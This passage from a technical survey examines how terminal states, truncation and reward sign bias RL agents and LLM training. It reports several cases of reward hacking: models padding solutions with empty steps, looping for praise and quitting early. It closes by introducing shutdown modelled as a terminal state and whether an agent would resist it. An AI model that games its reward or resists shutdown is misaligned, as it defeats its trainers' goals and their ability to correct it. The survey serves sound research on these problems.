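| Actual delay | 47.4 | 130.6 | 83.9 |
| Actual delay, centred rewards | 139.7 | 234.8 | 220.7 |

Ignoring the lost time gave the worst results everywhere, and cars trained this way crashed in every test episode. Evidently, treating an interruption as if no time had passed can do more harm than treating it as the end of the episode. Using the correct delay beat recording a false ending only when the rewards were also centred, meaning that the average reward was subtracted from every step to keep the value estimates small. The advantage also depended on the algorithm. With SAC, the full method improved the score on two tracks but lowered it from 256.5 to 186.8 on Oschersleben.

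Interventions that prevent accidents are harder to handle. If a supervisor always stops a robot one step before a staircase, the robot never acts from that spot, so V(s′) is a guess that may be much too high. A truncation with no penalty would then leave the robot walking towards the stairs. An explicit penalty for the stop solves this, and the designer can choose its size. A false terminal flag also acts as a penalty when rewards are positive, but its size is γV(s′), which changes as the agent improves.

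### Lost lives and abandoned episodes

Atari games raise the same question because many give the player several lives. DQN's creators stored each lost life as an ending during training. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) calls this essential for matching their results. According to *Observe and Look Further* (2018), the practice makes agents averse to risk.

However, the game continues after a lost life. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the bricks stay broken for the next life. An agent that treats a lost life as the end of the episode can't learn that losing a life is better in some positions than in others. *Dopamine* (2018), a research framework, reports that ending episodes at a lost life helps in some simpler games but hinders learning in others, and switches this off by default. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends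 ending episodes only when the game is over. It argues that the extra signal is of questionable value and that researchers should use as little game-specific information as possible. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested agents with and without the signal and concluded that scores from the two settings are not comparable.

Some programs stop an episode because it is going badly. In *The Courage to Stop*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) restart the environment when the agent's value estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold is the median estimate at the same step of recent episodes, adjusted so that the agent stays longer in situations it hasn't yet learned well. In a maze with long dead ends, an ordinary SAC agent got stuck at about 60 points out of 100, while the agent with early restarts did nearly as well in long mazes as in short ones.

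The flag matters a lot here because the program abandons episodes in the states with the lowest values. With a distance penalty, recording each abandoned episode as an ending would teach the agent to enter dead ends to get restarted. Liu and colleagues' published algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state for each step, but no terminal flag, so an abandoned episode counts as a truncation and the dead end keeps its low value.

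## Rewards learned from demonstrations and human feedback

In most of the tasks so far, a designer wrote the reward and could choose its sign. Some tasks are easier to demonstrate than to describe, so programs can learn rewards from people's demonstrations or approval. The sign then comes from a formula or from people's habits, but the terminal flag still sets the value after an ending to zero.

### Three rewards from one classifier

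Adversarial imitation trains a classifier, called the discriminator, alongside the agent. The classifier takes a single step, consisting of a state and an action, and estimates the probability D that it came from an expert's demonstrations rather than the agent. The agent's reward is a function of D, so it earns more when its steps look like the expert's. As the agent improves, the classifier is retrained on the agent's new steps. The best-known such method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced by Ho and Ermon in 2016.

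Three formulas for the reward are common. All of them rise with D, but their signs differ:

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | −1.20 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | −0.36 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

The first formula creates a survival bias, because even an agent with D = 0.3 on every step can expect a return of about 36 at γ = 0.99 if it never ends the episode. The second creates a termination bias, because an agent that imitates well enough to get D = 0.7 on every step can expect about −36 if it never ends the episode, so it does better by ending at once.

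*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of survival bias. The expert moves from a first state to a second, then to the goal. The agent goes back from the second state to the first once before reaching the goal. The step from the first state to the second makes up half of both the expert's and the agent's data, so an ideal classifier gives it D = 0.5. The step into the goal gets 2/3, and the step back, which the expert never takes, gets 0. With the reward −log(1 − D) and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns a return of 1.78 and the agent's detour earns 2.44, so the agent learns to make more detours.

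With these rewards, the direct route is better only if γ is below about 0.73. If the agent copied the expert perfectly, D would be 0.5 at both steps and the limit would fall to 0.62. γ is usually set higher than that, so the reward makes even a perfect imitator start looping.

The same bias can make an agent seem to have learned from demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the classifier's output at 0.5, which turns −log(1 − D) into a constant reward of 0.69 per step, and trained the one-legged Hopper with it. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

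### A learned reward for the absorbing state

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the method that Kostrikov and colleagues propose, no longer fixes the value after an ending at zero. Whenever an episode reaches a terminal state, the program adds one more step to the stored data, from the absorbing state to itself. An extra input is 1 in that state and 0 in all others. The program treats the expert's episodes the same way, so the classifier also learns a D for the absorbing state, which gives a reward r(s_a). The return from the last real step of an episode becomes

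r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a)/(1 − γ)

instead of r(s_T, a_T) alone. Kostrikov and colleagues let the agent learn the second term by bootstrapping, because calculating it directly made training much less stable.

Suppose the expert reaches a goal in 10 steps and the agent needs 50. Absorbing steps then make up one in 11 of the expert's stored steps and one in 51 of the agent's, so an ideal classifier gives the absorbing state D = 0.82. DAC's published algorithm uses log D − log(1 − D), which makes r(s_a) equal to 1.53. At γ = 0.99, finishing adds 152 to the agent's return, so the agent learns to finish sooner. If the agent ended its episodes after 5 steps, r(s_a) would be −0.61 and ending would subtract 60 from its return. The learned reward therefore pushes the length of the agent's episodes towards the expert's. If the expert never falls and the agent does, only the agent's data contain absorbing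 steps, and the learned reward heavily penalizes falling.

Extending the reward to the absorbing state removes the bias even from −log(1 − D). Once the classifier can't tell the agent from the expert, the reward is 0.69 at every step, before and after the episode ends. Like any constant that a designer also adds to the absorbing state, it gives the agent no reason to end the episode early or prolong it.

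Kostrikov and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks or push one block against another as quickly as possible. People had recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D) and no reward for the absorbing state, the agent failed completely, while DAC soon learned to imitate the demonstrations. DAC also needed about a tenth as many environment steps as earlier methods, but that gain comes from reusing old experience and is little evidence about the effect of episode ends.

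### Whether a mixed sign removes the bias

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* proposes a simpler remedy. It keeps the absorbing state's reward at zero and uses log D − log(1 − D) as the reward function, which it calls neutral because the reward can be positive or negative.

The argument assumes a perfect classifier that gives +R for every action the expert would take and −R for any other. An agent that stops just short of the goal and steps back and forth receives −R, +R, −R and so on, which is worth less than the +R for finishing. An agent that leaves by a wrong exit also gets −R on its last step, so agents have no incentive to loop or end the episode early.

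The proof assumes that one wrong action sets the agent back by only one step. Suppose the expert climbs ten steps to a goal, and an agent on the ninth can jump back to the bottom in one move. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 1, while jumping down and climbing again forever is worth 79. A classifier that kept learning would correct this, since the climbing steps would become as common in the agent's data as in the expert's and their reward would fall to zero. Preventing the loop therefore depends on the classifier's continued training, because the range of the reward formula doesn't guarantee it.

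In the table of rewards, the neutral reward is almost the same as log D when D is small, because log(1 − D) is then close to zero, and almost the same as −log(1 − D) when D is near 1. A classifier easily recognises an untrained agent, so D starts small and the agent begins with a termination bias. Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted this bias in AIRL, an imitation method that uses the same reward, and said that its agents commonly learned to finish episodes early.

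The neutral-reward paper tested five small grid tasks. Two of them, Empty and DoorKey, end only at the goal. The other three can also end in failure, when the agent opens the wrong one of four doors (GoToDoor), opens a blue door before a red one (RedBlueDoors) or touches lava (DistShift). These are the success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each:

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
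|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The neutral reward did best, though its lead over log D in GoToDoor is only about two episodes out of 60. DAC's 0.26 in that task is about what an agent would achieve by opening one of the four doors at random. This fits a weakness in DAC's design, which represents every ending by the same absorbing state. In the example with the slow agent, a step into lava with D = 0.01 would give −4.6, but the ending after it would still be worth 152. However, the paper used its own version of DAC, which did not reuse old experience and learned slowly, so some of its failures may reflect unfinished training.

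All five tasks reward finishing, which suits an agent that starts with a termination bias. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tried the same formulas on simulated robots and a two-legged walker. On this scale, 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert:

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
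| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

In the first three tasks, where an episode ends if the robot gets into a bad position, the neutral reward failed just as log D did, with scores that agree to three decimal places. In HalfCheetah and Reacher, which have no early endings, all three formulas worked. The failures probably occurred because the robots learned to fall before they learned to walk. Short episodes would then keep the agent away from most of the states in the demonstrations, so the classifier could still easily distinguish its behaviour from them and D would stay small.

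A reward that can be either positive or negative is still biased, but the bias depends on how well the classifier separates the two sets of data and on the learning algorithm. In BipedalWalker, the neutral reward did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, which reuses old experience.

Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people think, because −log(1 − D) did well on every task tested. But these tasks mostly reward staying upright or run for a fixed time, so they could hardly have revealed the bias. A positive reward can also be too high. When Wang used e^D, which gives at least 1 and at most 2.72 for any step, the agent scored about 0 in Ant and 0.24 in Walker2d.

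### Tests that expose a lucky bias

An imitation method with a survival bias looks good on Hopper, and one with a termination bias looks good in a maze. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave et al., 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, therefore tests each method on a pair of tasks with opposite rewards.

EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− have the same three states. Every action in the first state leads to the second, where the agent can go back to the first or move to the third, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode stops after 10 steps. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going back, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode as soon as it can. An agent that ignores the demonstrations and always prefers one option will pass one test and fail the other.

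Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL on both tasks, with 15 training runs each. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. A researcher comparing GAIL with a new method could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which implementation they used.

They also tested a method that learns a reward from comparisons between clips of behaviour. Some runs matched the expert and others were no better than random. The program compared clips of equal length and ignored episode endings. In these tasks, all such clips have the same total reward, so the comparisons provided no information about the reward. Whether the agent stayed or left therefore depended on the reward its network happened to start with.

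Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, shows that a reward bias that happens to suit the task can be enough for an agent to learn it without demonstrations. She removed the part of the classifier's training that uses the expert's data, which left a network that gave about the same negative reward for everything. On several mazes and simple 3D tasks that end only at success, the resulting agent learned quickly from images, while ordinary GAIL, which had the demonstrations, failed. The agent's only useful signal was that finishing stopped the penalties. In a task where lava also ended the episode, it learned nothing useful. Dsouza expected any fixed negative reward to work equally well, but several constants she tried did not, so the effect is less dependable than the theory suggests.

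A common precaution is to make every episode the same length, so that its end doesn't indicate whether the agent succeeded. The *seals* software, maintained by Freire and colleagues' group, provides versions of standard tasks that never report an ending before a fixed number of steps. This removes both biases, but the demonstrations must then show what to do after reaching the goal, and Dsouza points out that the right action at that point may be unclear.

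### Imitation methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers try to make adversarial rewards more stable, but this does not settle which sign the rewards should have. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, criticises −log(1 − D) because it grows sharply as D approaches 1, and describes a method that caps it. The capped reward is still never negative, so the agent gains by avoiding the end of the episode.

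*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) points out that a classifier that perfectly separates the demonstrations from the agent's own behavior gives the agent a nearly constant reward. In a task where episodes can end early, the sign of that reward would determine whether the agent learns to survive or to end the episode.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) splits the reward calculation into two stages. The first estimates how much more often the expert takes a step than the agent does, and the second turns this ratio into a reward. A language model then searches for a better second-stage formula. The three formulas in the table differ only in that stage, so a search that scored candidates on walking robots alone could easily choose one that gives a survival bonus.

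*Arrive and Survive* (2026), a method from outside imitation learning, corrects for endings explicitly. It trains agents to reach goals by learning which states tend to follow which actions. Suppose one action always leads to the goal, while another leads there half the time and otherwise ends the episode in failure. If the agent learns only from the futures it observed, both actions seem to lead to the goal every time, because a failed episode has no later states. *Arrive and Survive* tracks what share of each action's future survives and uses the logarithm of that share to correct the agent's choices. In the example, the risky action would lose about 0.69, since log 0.5 is about −0.69. The method needs only a single bit that marks a failure. Time limits remain a weakness, because the method counts an episode as survived even if time ran out just before the agent would have failed.

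### Positive circuits in human reward

People can also give rewards directly, for instance by pressing one key for praise and another for blame as they watch the agent. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that trainers gave more praise than blame in two earlier experiments, one with Tetris and one with a car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. This was true of 45 of the 46 trainers, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

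This creates the same problem as a survival bonus. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a goal 19 steps away and −0.5 for each step back. At γ = 0.99, walking to the goal returns 17.4, while stepping forward and back forever returns 25.4. Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. With γ = 1, repeating a loop that earns any net praise forever returns more than any finite reward for finishing.

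In their first experiment, they trained new agents on models of the rewards that 19 people had given in the car task, using 15 discount factors for each model. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, with the car never reaching the top within the 400-step limit. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The original trainers had worked with agents that maximized only immediate reward, so they might have rewarded an agent differently if it had maximized future reward as well.

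The second experiment removed this doubt. In it, 42 people trained agents live on a 30-cell grid, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success again fell as γ rose. For each value of γ, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than any agent that did. Trainers seemed to notice, and most of those with γ at 0.99 or above gave more blame than praise. One reported that only the punishment key had worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 learned rewards contained at least one positive circuit.

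An agent with γ = 0 avoids the problem, because it never counts the praise that a loop would bring later. Knox and Stone recommended heavy discounting for this reason in their earlier conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. But the trainer then has to teach every move, since the agent can't work out a route from praise at the goal.

### Making the task continue

Knox and Stone's other solution changes the value of the ending by returning the agent to the start when it reaches the goal and having it learn as if this were an ordinary step. The target for the last step becomes r + γV(start) instead of r. In the example with the goal 19 steps away, an agent that keeps walking to the goal and starting over gets +1 on every step, which is worth 100, so it no longer prefers the loop worth 25.4.

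They repeated the grid experiment this way with 107 trainers. Agents with γ = 0.99 now had the highest rate of full success, though the differences between values of γ below 1 were small. More praise was no longer correlated with failure.

Far-sighted agents had also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone placed successfully trained agents on ten cells away from the best route, and 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all of them. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one agent each did so at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1, and none did at lower values. (Agents with different discount factors may have visited different cells in training, which could explain part of the first result.)

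These agents updated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone therefore tested a planner that mostly updates cells near the agent. In the continuing task, agents with this planner took 272 steps on average to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the full method. Knox and Stone suspect that praise was again the cause. Praise raised the value of the cells around the agent, while cells the agent hadn't reached kept their initial value of zero. To an agent with positive rewards, an unexplored cell therefore looked as bad as the end of an episode.

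A last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. In the episodic version, a trainer could no longer succeed by punishing every action, because the agent would enter the pit to end the penalties. In the continuing version, the pit and the goal both sent the agent back to the start, so they differed only in the trainer's feedback. With full updates, agents were far more likely to reach the goal ten times in the continuing version. With local updates, the two versions did not differ significantly, although Knox and Stone had expected the pit to widen the gap between them.

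### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

Human judgments can create a loop of positive reward even when people don't praise individual steps. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, their agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) attributes this to confusing reward with value. The top of the ladder is worth reaching because the key is near, so people prefer a clip that ends there, even if the player hasn't yet earned anything. The usual learning method assumes that people judged only the rewards within the clip, so it assigns a reward to the top of the ladder itself. The agent can collect that reward on every step, whereas completing the level ends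 the game and all further reward.

They show with a small example how an error in one state's reward can mislead an agent. The agent waits in an ordinary state, with a 1% chance per step of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can either stay or move on to a goal worth 20, after which it has to wait again. Going for the goal every time earns an average of 0.19 per step. If the learned reward wrongly gives the intermediate state +1, staying there appears to earn 1 per step, and going for the goal only 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

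Marklund and colleagues also prove that, if people include the value of the next state when they compare single steps, the learned reward equals that value plus an unknown constant, given enough data. The constant has no effect in their example because the example never ends. In a game that ends, the constant could determine whether the agent waits on the ladder or loses on purpose. They caution that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition exactly, and the ladder example illustrates the theory without testing it.

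The shaping formula of Ng, Harada and Russell suggests a way to use such judgments without rewarding the agent for waiting. If the learned score served as the potential Φ, with Φ = 1 on the top rung and γ = 0.99, each step of waiting there would give a reward of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 instead of +1. The agent would still need a separate reward for completing the level.

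## Language models that choose when to stop

A language model can end its episode at any step, whereas the agent in the corridor must first walk to the pit. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and finishes by writing a special end-of-sequence token. Agents that use tools, such as programs that repair software by running commands, often have a "submit" action that ends a whole task in the same way.

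*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds a token. The end-of-sequence token leads to an absorbing state with no reward. The step that adds this token earns the reward for the answer, such as 1 for a correct solution, and all earlier steps earn 0.

According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all language model training uses γ = 1. The value of stopping is then the probability that the current answer is right, and the value of continuing is the probability that the later answer will be right. Length itself does not change the return. A lower γ would favour short answers. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 100 tokens is worth 0.91 and one of 2,000 tokens is worth 0.14.

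A single reward at the end doesn't show which parts of a long solution were good. Many trainers therefore add a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning. If they sum its scores, the sign of the scores affects when the language model stops. Ten mediocre steps at +0.5 total 5, while four good steps at +0.8 total 3.2, so the language model gains by padding its answer. If the scores are negative, it gains by stopping early. Four steps at −0.3 total −1.2, which is lower than one bad step at −0.8 or an empty answer at 0.

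### Padding with empty steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems and found that it padded its solutions. The model received a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus a score between 0 and 1 for each step. It learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of just one word or an emoji. In one example, which received a total reward of 146.42, a step containing only the word "nothing" scored 0.13. At that rate, 39 empty steps earn more reward than a correct answer.

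Clip, the first of two remedies Gao and colleagues tried, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so an ordinary step gets zero and a poor one is penalized. This removes the incentive to pad the answer with extra steps, but if there were no reward for correctness, an empty answer would be the safest choice.

The second remedy, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing. The sum telescopes, as in potential-based shaping, so the total equals the first step's score. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, they receive 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 0.9. Adding twenty empty steps would not change that total.

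These are the accuracies on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and summed scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy fell sharply in later passes. The remedies prevented this drop, but the step scores then raised accuracy by less than a point over training on correctness alone.

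Averaging the scores doesn't prevent padding either. In a solution with one wrong step out of four, 75% of the steps are correct, but if the model splits the three correct steps into 19, the share rises to 95%. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that when 40% of the reward came from the share of correct steps, the model broke simple operations into needless sub-steps. This reward scheme also gave the lowest accuracy of the four compared. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) reports similar splitting when the reward covers all steps before the first error. Leaving the last few of those steps unrewarded substantially reduced the splitting.

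In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why padding can appear so early in training. They study a small recommender system that suggests up to ten items in a row to lead a user gradually towards a target item. They prove that if the system stops with the same probability at every step and the average step reward is always positive, training drives that probability to zero. In their experiments, the lists grew to nearly the maximum length within a few hundred updates and became almost identical for all users.

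Hou and colleagues acknowledge that long lists may be best in this task. But the system learned to lengthen its lists before it learned which items to choose. When the researchers subtracted the average step reward from every step, adding an item no longer raised the total reward on average, and the system found better lists.

### Plans without solutions and answers without steps

Summed scores can also make a language model stop before the difficult part. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used a process reward model that gives wrong steps negative scores. One of their examples has three steps of planning, with a total score of 2.71, followed by six steps of solution, with a total of −0.17. The model would get a higher score by stopping after the plan, and in training it learned to plan without solving the problem. Training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80,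 the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training.

An alternative is to value an answer at its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. Ten steps at 0.5 are worth 0.5 and four steps at 0.8 are worth 0.8, so adding steps can't raise an answer's value. Training with this rule stayed stable for more than 200 training steps. However, each extra step in an answer is another chance to lower the minimum, so the safest answer is a very short one with nothing wrong in it. Around training step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without access to the steps that follow, so it rated these phrases highly.

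Cheng and colleagues fixed this by also rewarding correct final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. Adding the same rewards to the summed scores had not prevented the collapse at step 25, so using the minimum made a difference. The minimum combined with correctness rewards averaged 53.3 across five benchmarks. The minimum alone averaged 48.3, as did correctness rewards alone. The paper prints 49.3 for the minimum, but its five scores average 48.3. Nearly all of the improvement came from one benchmark.

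In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a model on step scores after subtracting the average score, so below-average steps counted as negative. The model's answers shrank to short, meaningless strings. They hypothesize that several low scores near the start make the whole opening less likely, and that one good score later can't make up for it, but they give no measurements of the run. The result also fits the effect of a negative reward per step, but only loosely, because their formula credits each token with the score of its own passage alone. A token that ends the answer therefore gets no credit for the penalties it avoids.

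They fixed this by adding the same amount to the score of every token in an answer. The amount was positive if the answer was better than the model's other answers to the same problem and negative if it was worse. With this change, a small model solved 64.4% of the MATH test problems, compared with 61.2% when it was trained on correctness alone.

### Length effects that come from normalisation

The training algorithm can change the length of answers even if the reward does not depend on length. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This result, the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer.

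The original version of GRPO then averages over the tokens in each answer. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but only −0.0001 in an answer of 10,000. Training therefore does little to discourage long wrong answers. Among correct answers, averaging favours short ones, since each of their tokens receives a larger share of the advantage.

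*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives all tokens equal weight instead. This made the growth in answer length healthier and raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 41 to 42. The reward stayed the same, so it can't explain the change in length. *VL Norm* (2025) compared three ways of averaging on four combinations of task and model, and their mean accuracies were within two points of each other.

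GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can magnify a tiny penalty. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tested penalties on the length of wrong answers with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. All three led to a lasting collapse in which the model hardly reasoned any more and lost accuracy, while training without the penalty stayed stable. The division probably explains why the size of the penalty mattered so little. If a model gives two wrong answers to a hard problem, with penalties of 0.01 and 0.02, their normalised advantages are +1 and −1, exactly as they would be with penalties of 0.1 and 0.2. On problems that the model always gets wrong, it can raise its reward only by shortening its answers.

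Subtracting an average reward from every step can teach a model to write fewer steps. In one of Rahman and colleagues' schemes, each correct step earned 1 divided by the number of steps, so a perfect solution of any length earned 1 in total. The algorithm then subtracted the average step reward from each step. If that average is 0.2, a perfect one-step solution gets 0.8 and a perfect ten-step solution gets 10 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −1. The model learned to write its whole solution as a single step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same behavior when they subtracted an average per step, and avoided it by subtracting an average per token instead.

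Shrinking answers are weak evidence about the reward unless researchers hold the normalisation and length limits fixed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank to almost nothing under GRPO although the model was rewarded only for the outcome. The reasoning may not have helped with those questions, or GRPO's bias towards short correct answers may have contributed. *ExpRL* (2026) trained a model with step scores and found that many of the model's answers had at most one marked step, but attributes this mainly to how the training handled overlong answers.

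### Answers that reach the length limit

Trainers also limit how many tokens an answer may have. If the model reaches the limit before finishing, the program cuts the answer off and usually scores it as a failure, since there is no final answer to check. How much this matters depends on the limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an evaluation in which a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of answers and accuracy was 51.55%, while a limit of 512 tokens cut off only 3.0% and accuracy was 92.04%.

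Scoring answers as failures when they are cut off by the length limit teaches the model that sound but long reasoning is bad. If half the answers to a problem are cut off, the model may learn to finish sooner, which is right only when the limit is part of the task. *DLER* (2025) also reports that early in training, all 16 sampled answers scored zero on about half of the problems, many because of the limit. When all the answers to a problem get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them, so it learned mainly from easy problems. Its answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000.

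An algorithm with a value estimate could bootstrap at the length limit, as for other truncations, but GRPO has no value estimate. DAPO first masked cut-off answers, leaving them out of the update, which raised its AIME score from 30 to 36. It later added a penalty that starts at 0 for answers of 16,384 tokens or fewer and grows linearly to 1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adding this penalty raised the score from 38 to 41.

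With masking, training penalizes wrong answers but ignores any that run past the length limit, so on a hard problem the model can avoid the penalty by not finishing. In *VL Norm*'s comparison, masking produced the longest answers and the graded penalty the shortest, and neither worked well. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking helped with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, made almost no difference at 24,000 and hurt at 32,000. A higher limit cuts off fewer good answers, so masking protects fewer of them from being penalized.

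Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) show in *EasyPPO* that masking cut-off answers can make a model stop finishing its answers. They trained a model on programming problems with PPO, which learns a value estimate alongside the policy. When they left cut-off answers out of the training of both, the share of cut-off answers rose towards 100%. The average reward of finished answers also rose, but the overall reward stayed low.

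They prove that, if the value estimate is accurate for finished answers, this kind of masking maximises the average reward among finished answers alone. Suppose a model can write either short programs that always finish and score 0.6 on average, or elaborate ones that finish only 10% of the time but then score 0.9. Masking favours the elaborate programs, although their true average is 0.09 if unfinished programs score 0.

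Zhou and colleagues mask cut-off answers only in the policy update, so those answers still count toward the value estimate. If half the answers are cut off and score 0, and the rest average 0.6, the estimate is 0.3. Finished answers score 0.3 above that on average, so training encourages finishing. With full masking, the estimate would be 0.6 and finished answers would have no average advantage. Masking only in the policy update gave the highest reward of the three treatments they compared, but cut-offs still surged once, near step 160.

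### Agents that should sometimes give up

An agent that uses tools may be right to stop without a result. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents whose tools sometimes fail. In some episodes the agent can succeed by trying again, and in others it has to switch to another tool. In the rest, no approach works and the agent should hand the case to a person.

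A completed task earns up to 1. The reward falls by 0.02 for each step after the twelfth, but not below 0.3. An incomplete task earns at most 0.3, in proportion to the number of required actions the agent carried out. Making the same call four times reduces either reward to zero. The agent therefore can't gain by abandoning a task it could complete without making the same call four times.

The agent earns no extra reward for giving up correctly. If every route is blocked after it has carried out two of four required actions, it earns 0.15 whether it stops at once or keeps trying different calls. Chen and colleagues teach it to stop through written instructions and practice on impossible tasks, and they don't claim that it learned to stop from the reward.

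They left out a reward for stopping because it could encourage agents to quit too soon. Even a reward given only on impossible tasks carries this risk. Suppose it is 1, the same as the reward for completing a task, and the agent thinks a task is 30% likely to be impossible and completes 40% of the possible ones. Ignoring partial credit and the step penalty, stopping is worth 0.3 and continuing is worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the agent gives up on a task that is probably possible. For an agent that completes 80% of possible tasks, continuing is worth 0.56, so it would continue. The reward would therefore encourage quitting most at the start of training, when agents most need practice.

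Training raised the agents' success rate on new tasks with failing tools from 20.1% to 26.4%, measured without the extra recovery advice they had during training. The tests left out impossible tasks because the benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly, so the results don't show whether the trained agents recognise when to give up.

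## Shutdown modelled as a terminal state

Theorists who study whether an agent would resist permanent shutdown often represent shutdown, or the agent's death, as a terminal state, using the same mathematics as for the end of a training episode. The agent soon begins another episode after one ends in training, but not after permanent shutdown. In these models, whether the agent resists shutdown depends largely on the value of the terminal state.

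### Death in an idealised agent

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the action with the highest expected return. No computer could run it, but its definition is exact enough to prove theorems about.

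After each action, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward. In AIXI's models, the probabilities of all possible observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance of death, because an agent that receives nothing can't choose another action. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of dying on that step.

The agent values an action by multiplying the probability of each possible observation by the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, then adding up the results. If death is certain, every observation has probability 0, so the action's value is 0 whatever the rewards are. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent acts exactly as if death were an absorbing state with reward 0, although no designer set that reward.

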